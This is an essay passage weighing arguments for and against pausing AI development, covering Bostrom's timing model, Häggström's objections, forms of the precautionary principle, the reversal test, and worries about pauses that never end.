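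The result applies to technology as a whole, but a pause would stop only AI, and work on vaccines and pandemic detection would continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting safe technologies and discouraging dangerous ones may do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. They also give an example in which safety measures improve with time rather than with technology. Acceleration can then make technology advance faster than safety measures, which in their example lowers the chance of survival from above zero to zero. Pause advocates fear something similar, because they expect alignment research and international agreements to take years however fast the models improve.

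In the paper's section on transition risk, the effect of acceleration is ambiguous. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing it sooner doesn't change the total risk, and only never doing it helps. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, speed can raise the total, although a strong policy response might offset this. If all the risk comes from developing technology, a complete halt is the safest option. In conference slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give "building an AI with unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. So the theory doesn't clearly favour speed for the danger that most worries people who want a pause.

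In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate which minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, goes too far in taking this to mean that pausing merely increases exposure to danger. The newsletter itself quotes a passage saying that faster growth can increase transition risk, and a positive growth rate for technology overall is compatible with a temporary halt in one field.

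### Bostrom's surgery

A background risk to civilization of around 0.1% a year gives only a modest reason to hurry. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds a much stronger reason by counting the ordinary deaths of living people. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who exist now. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for otherwise fatal heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

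His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. He assumes a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

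The 97% limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be about 33%. The model also leaves out launching later, the option that matters most for a pause.

Bostrom adds that option by letting the risk fall as safety work progresses. To match the average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before launch, so each year of waiting has to reduce the AI risk enough to make up for those deaths. If the AI risk is 10%, the first year of waiting has to cut it by about 2.2 percentage points, which means safety work has to reduce the risk by about a fifth every year. Someone who cared only about the survival of civilization, and who accepted Ord's figures, would wait a year for a cut of about 0.07 points. On these assumptions, the person-affecting view requires a cut about thirty times as large. The model probably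 overstates the harm of a short delay, though, because the actual death rate of 170,000 people a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, well below the 2.5% he assumes.

In this model the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *s*),

where *m*<sub>0</sub> is the death rate before launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> the death rate after a successful launch, and *s* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk is already lower than this, the model recommends launching at once. Applied to a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

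| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest delays are justified when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting adds too little safety to justify the deaths that occur during the delay, and if it is very fast, the work is finished soon and a long delay is unnecessary.

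Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. If people care less about years in the distant future, or value a thousandth year of life less than a fortieth, they should wait longer. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, they should usually launch sooner. A society that gives priority to the worst off should also launch sooner, because the old and the sick have the least to lose and may not live to see a later launch. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most people could expect to live that long.

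His practical advice comes from a version of his model in which the speed of safety progress changes over time. Before the system exists, researchers have to work on weaker models and theory. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks a pause would be worth much more late than early.

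This advice depends on the model's assumption that catastrophe can happen only at launch. In the model, a developer can keep a finished system in the laboratory for years with no risk that it will escape or be stolen. A late pause also requires a developer far enough ahead of its competitors to stop. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead to work on safety, but he notes that present leads are a few months at most.

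He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and he lists many ways an attempted pause could backfire, including by pushing the work into military programmes or becoming a permanent ban.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom's model deliberately gives no weight to people who don't exist yet. He acknowledges this and cites his 2003 paper, which showed that very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they reduce existential risk. Leaving those generations out greatly affects how long it seems best to wait. In the table's case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launching after 8.8 years gives living people a life expectancy of about 774 years, with a 32% chance that everyone dies. Waiting 20 years instead would reduce their life expectancy by about 8%, to about 713 years,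 and the risk by 14 percentage points, to 18%. At Ord's rate, the extra wait would add less than one percentage point of background risk. Even a modest concern for future generations, who would never exist if everyone died, would be enough to favour the longer wait.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one perspective a "deniability clause". He worries that policymakers will take the conclusions literally, while Bostrom can always say they aren't his recommendations. In replies to readers, Bostrom has said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He has also argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people. Studying one view at a time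 is normal in philosophy, and Bostrom's subtitle does mention "existing people". Still, the surgery comparison, which is the part most people will remember, appears in the abstract without any such condition.

Häggström also objects that living people care about more than how long and how well they live. He suspects that the average person wouldn't accept a 95% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, or even a 1% chance, for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom argues that the wish to wait for the sake of one's grandchildren roughly cancels the wish to hurry for the sake of one's grandparents, but this covers only relatives who are already alive. The model leaves out the preference of a living person who wants humanity to continue after her death.

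Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a patient chooses the operation for himself, whereas launching superintelligence would affect everybody. Delay also harms people who might not agree to it, such as someone with a terminal illness that superintelligence could cure. That is a reason to ask them too, but it doesn't show that a laboratory may decide for everyone.

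Another objection starts from a footnote where Bostrom says the AI risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about the future should think the first is worse, because in the second the survivors could rebuild.

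Bostrom replied that the simple model determines only when life expectancy would rise, not whether a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same. The first reply is fair, but the objection also applies to his timing model, which in the example above favors launching at a 32% risk. The second reply is less convincing when a developer knows the risk and launches anyway.

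## The precautionary principle and the status quo

All these calculations need estimates of risks that nobody can measure well. Many people who favour a pause see that uncertainty as itself a reason for caution, an idea that environmental lawyers call the precautionary principle. The principle is a family of rules for acting against serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time scientists had established that it damaged people's lungs, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. With AI, the fear is that nobody would have proof of the danger until a catastrophe had happened.

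### Weak and strong forms

A well-known weak form of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one argument for delay, but it doesn't require any particular measure, and it applies only to cost-effective ones.

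A well-known example of the strong form comes from a 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Under this version, any activity that threatens to harm health or the environment calls for precautions, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. Whoever proposes the activity "should bear the burden of proof". The harm need not be irreversible, and the statement sets no limit on the cost of the precautions.

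The 2023 pause letter was closer to the Wingspread Statement than to the Rio Declaration, because it expected developers to be confident of good effects before they built powerful systems. But it was much narrower in scope, covering only the largest training runs.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) that the strong form of the precautionary principle can't guide anyone, and wrote in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it "leads in no direction at all". He takes it to require strict regulation of any scientifically plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation can also cause harm, he argues, so the same rule forbids regulating.

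Sunstein describes several ways caution can kill. Long testing keeps good drugs from patients as well as bad ones. A ban on nuclear power probably means burning more coal. Expensive rules also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. A stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from six to more than 100 lives annually. By some estimates, regulation causes one death for every $7 million spent, which would mean nearly 30 deaths a year from the arsenic rule. He doesn't endorse that figure, but a regulator who must guard against every plausible harm can't ignore it.

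Pausing AI raises the same problems. A pause could delay cures, push development into military programmes, and leave societies with less money for protection against pandemics. The background-risk argument extends Sunstein's point from lost benefits to survival. If AI might prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague, a rule against running any plausible risk of catastrophe forbids both pausing and building AI.

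This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a pause is right simply because AI might be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the two risks are similar in size. Sunstein himself wanted regulators to weigh the competing risks on the facts and to give low-probability catastrophes careful attention. The Wingspread statement allows some of this weighing, because it requires an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action". In environmental assessments, "no action" usually means not going ahead with a project. Anyone who applied the statement conscientiously to AI would therefore have to study the world without AI, including that world's wars and pandemics.

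The objection doesn't refute the weak form of the precautionary principle. Sunstein calls weak versions "unobjectionable and important", and the background-risk argument gives no reason to disagree. The argument might show that a particular pause isn't cost-effective, but it can't show that uncertainty about AI is a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Some critics think this makes the weak form too obvious to matter. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* summarizes their complaint as a dilemma in which weak versions tend to be trivial and strong ones incoherent. In the AI debate, the weak form isn't quite trivial. Cowen complained that people worried about AI had never produced a proper model of the danger. Under the Rio rule, the lack of a model is no reason to delay fairly cheap measures such as outside audits and alignment research. Whether the rule also supports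 a pause depends on how much would be lost by pausing, which the two sides dispute.

### Judging the precaution by the same standard

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel (2014) tries to defend a stronger version of the principle than Rio's. He builds each version from a harm to avoid, a level of evidence that the harm is possible, and a precaution to take. The precaution must also be proportionate, which Steel defines as consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version that recommends a precaution doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency means that, among consistent precautions, the version recommends those with smaller drawbacks.

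In one version of the precautionary principle, the harm is human extinction, the evidence required is a scientifically plausible mechanism, and the precaution is an AI pause enforced by airstrikes on data centres. Such strikes could plausibly start a nuclear war, which could conceivably cause extinction. This version fails because it would recommend against its own precaution. An agreed and verifiable pause doesn't have this problem.

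The background-risk argument is harder to deal with on Steel's terms. An opponent could say that even a peaceful pause leads to extinction by a plausible mechanism, such as a plague that AI would have stopped. One reply is to count only the catastrophes that a precaution causes, not those it fails to prevent. That makes the rule consistent, but anyone who cares mainly about human survival will find the distinction arbitrary. Another reply is to demand stronger evidence than a plausible story. The rule would then support a pause if the case for AI causing extinction met the higher standard and the case for AI preventing it didn't. This reply seems better, though the higher standard would also allow some AI projects that a cautious person would want to stop.

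Because of the efficiency requirement, Steel's rule favours audits or a staged release over a pause if they would make people as safe at lower cost.

### When the harm is ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), the risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors keep the strong burden of proof but apply it only to ruin, by which they mean harm that is both irreversible and spread through a whole system. They consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis enough for everything else. They think Sunstein's objection misses this distinction. A person who steps in front of a car doesn't cause everyone else to do so, and the accident may even teach others to be careful.

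Their main argument, like Cowen's about nuclear war, is that small risks of ruin add up, so a society that keeps taking them will eventually be ruined. They add that ruin is permanent, so its harm is effectively infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it.

They apply the test to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They would leave small amounts of nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, because a reactor accident is terrible but local and engineers have studied the risks extensively. But they put modified crops "squarely" under the principle because the plants can spread and interbreed across the planet. Many biologists would dispute that, so the result of the test depends heavily on who decides whether a harm could be system-wide. Extinction caused by AI clearly would be system-wide. By the same reasoning, a narrow AI tool that can fail only locally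 would not fall under the principle.

Alexander reached a similar conclusion in 2023 using the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to stake on a favourable bet that one can repeat. For a bet at even money, one should stake 2*p* − 1 of one's wealth, where *p* is the chance of winning. With a coin that wins 75% of the time, the gambler should stake half. Staking everything on every toss gives the highest average winnings, but only because a few gamblers win enormous fortunes. After ten tosses, the gambler has a 94% chance of being broke. Alexander agrees that technology has been a great bet overall, but he objects to staking all of civilization on one technology, however good the odds.

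Both arguments have a problem if waiting also carries a chance of ruin. If ruin is infinitely bad, a 50% chance and a one-in-a-million chance have the same infinite expected harm, so expected harm gives no reason to prefer a cautious delay to a reckless project. The Kelly criterion has the same problem. It maximizes the average logarithm of wealth, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, every option with any chance of total loss gets the same score. The gambler needs a safe place to keep the money he doesn't bet, and Cowen denies that civilization has an equivalent.

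The obvious fix is to choose whichever option has the lower total chance of ruin, which leads back to the break-even formula. The ruin argument then favours a pause only if the pause reduces AI risk by more than it adds in background risk. It also counts against a permanent halt, since living for centuries with nuclear weapons is the kind of repeated exposure that Taleb and colleagues warn about. Building AI isn't necessarily a single exposure either, because each more capable model could bring a new chance of disaster.

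Taleb and his co-authors would resist treating the two sides equally. They point out that nature has gone billions of years without destroying all life, which is a good reason not to worry much about asteroids but offers little reassurance about engineered viruses. They also distrust new technology as a cure for existing dangers. They compare the claim that the world needs genetically modified crops to prevent famine with urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money, and they would rather remove the source of a threat than add something new to counter it. For background risk, that would mean cutting warheads and dangerous virus research. These are sensible aims, but they need the same international cooperation as a pause, and governments have had decades to pursue them.

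The ruin argument still narrows the debate, because the only benefit of AI it counts is a lower chance of ruin. It excludes faster growth and relief from the national debt. It also excludes the ordinary deaths that Bostrom's surgery comparison depends on, because a society outlives its members. Taleb and his co-authors call it "an inappropriate ego trip" to equate risks to one's own life with risks to civilization, though someone dying of a curable disease might reasonably find this cold.

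They also argue that Cowen's agnosticism counts against his own position. Greater uncertainty about a new technology makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, but a greater chance of very good outcomes doesn't make up for a greater chance that civilization ends. People who distrust all forecasts about AI should therefore be more careful with it. The same reasoning also applies to uncertainty about war and disease, but people have lived with those dangers for longer and know more about them.

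### The reversal test

Sunstein thinks the strong principle owes much of its appeal to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would welcome an equal gain. People notice what they might lose from a new technology and overlook what they give up by going without it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect this kind of bias. Someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad, and that reducing it would not be good either, believes that the present level is better than the levels on either side. Few levels can be, so the person should explain why this one is.

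Anyone who thinks faster AI progress would be worse should therefore say whether slower progress would be better. Most advocates of a pause say yes, so they pass this test. Cowen wanted to go "full steam ahead", so he passes too. People who oppose both a pause and a push to go faster have difficulty, because competition, investment and the supply of chips determine the present pace, and there is no reason to expect them to produce the safest one.

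One possible answer from people in the middle is that enforcing a slower pace might cost more than the extra safety is worth. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of changing can justify staying put, and they mention America's reluctance to adopt the metric system. To test whether this is someone's real objection, we can imagine that an earthquake halves the world's output of AI chips for five years. If they wouldn't want governments to restore the old pace, they probably object to the politics of a pause rather than to slower AI.

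The test is more awkward for pause advocates when it is applied to AI's capability rather than its pace. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to train nothing more powerful than GPT-4, but it didn't ask them to withdraw GPT-4. That model had come out eight days before the date on the letter, and it would be odd if it happened to be the best system to stop at. Pause advocates can reply that people had at least some experience with GPT-4 and none with its successors, so the most capable existing system was a natural place to stop and check. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4 without a catastrophe, which is some evidence that the limit was too low, although they may have been lucky and the next system could still be dangerous.

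Bostrom and Ord note that their test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. The test is therefore more useful for judging whether to slow AI development somewhat than whether to stop it altogether.

Their own example was enhancing human intelligence, which they argued could reduce other dangers, such as pandemics and threats nobody has yet understood. They thought reducing overall risk might turn out to be a strong reason to enhance intelligence "as soon as possible". This is close to the background-risk argument, made 17 years before Cowen's essay. But they assumed a medically safe technique, and nobody can yet make the equivalent assumption about AI.

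### What would end a pause?

Another argument for waiting is that going ahead could cause extinction, which can't be undone, whereas a pause can be lifted if it turns out to be a mistake. The losses would then be some time and whatever lives AI would have saved. This is a strong reason to prefer a short delay when the risks look roughly equal. It is weaker if a catastrophe that AI would have prevented happens during the pause, or if the pause never ends.

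Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, raised the second possibility soon after the letter came out. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he asked the signatories whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press and the internet, why they had chosen six months, and how some of them could call GPT both unimpressive and dangerous. He also asked when anyone would know it was safe to resume, and why the precautionary principle wouldn't apply forever.

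Aaronson thought that people who shared Yudkowsky's views could answer all four. They would end the pause only once they understood AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why the systems wouldn't do anything bad. He found this position consistent but wasn't persuaded that the danger justified such a pause. He could imagine GPT-5 leading to everyone's death, but he could just as easily imagine it saving the world from other follies. But he said that one major tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough to make him support a pause.

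Alexis Hunt, commenting on the post, suggested a less demanding condition for ending a pause. It would last about 18 months, until governments had rules in place for the dangers they could already identify. Governments could meet that condition, whereas a mathematical guarantee might take decades. But Hunt also saw that if governments missed the deadline and extended it once, they could keep extending it. Another commenter, Henry Kautz, thought it was wishful thinking to expect a government moratorium to end after six months.

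Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting and economics, developed this worry in 2023. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He pointed out that some moratoriums end quickly, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, while others become lasting bans, as the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests did with the 1963 treaty.

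Barnett's main example was nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium, which became part of a plan to close all its reactors. This example is weakened by the fact that Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had only recently postponed the closures. In the United States, new plants remained legal, but nuclear capacity had hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules. This example is more worrying for anybody designing a pause, because growth stalled without anyone deciding to ban nuclear power.

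He also thought AI development would be especially hard to restart. If chips kept improving during the pause, developers could suddenly train much more powerful systems once it ended. Each extra year would make that jump larger and make governments more reluctant to allow it.

If only the chance of survival matters, the danger of a pause that never ends seems moderate. Ord's figures imply a background risk of about 0.08% a year, so a 30-year ban would add about 2.4 percentage points. If half of all short pauses turned into bans of that length, starting a short pause would add about 1.2 percentage points on average. A pause that cut AI risk from 10% to 8% would still be worthwhile, and the longer bans would also leave more time for safety research.

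Barnett was more concerned about what a long ban would require. He estimated that training a human-level system might eventually take only about $1 million of computation at 2023 prices, and the price of computing has historically halved every two or three years. As training became cheaper, more people could break the ban, and he thought that enforcing it for more than a few decades might require a global police state. Such a state might itself be an existential catastrophe, permanently ruining humanity's prospects, and a pause that led to it would not be reversible in any useful sense.

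An expiry date would reduce this danger. The pause would lapse unless governments agreed to renew it on the basis of published evidence, which would put the burden of proof back on those who wanted to continue it. An expiry date wouldn't stop a government determined to extend the pause, and it might end a pause that was still needed. Barnett accepted that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the evidence in 2023 fell well short of showing one. His standard has the problem that asbestos illustrates, which is that by the time the danger was clear, there might be little time left to agree on a pause.
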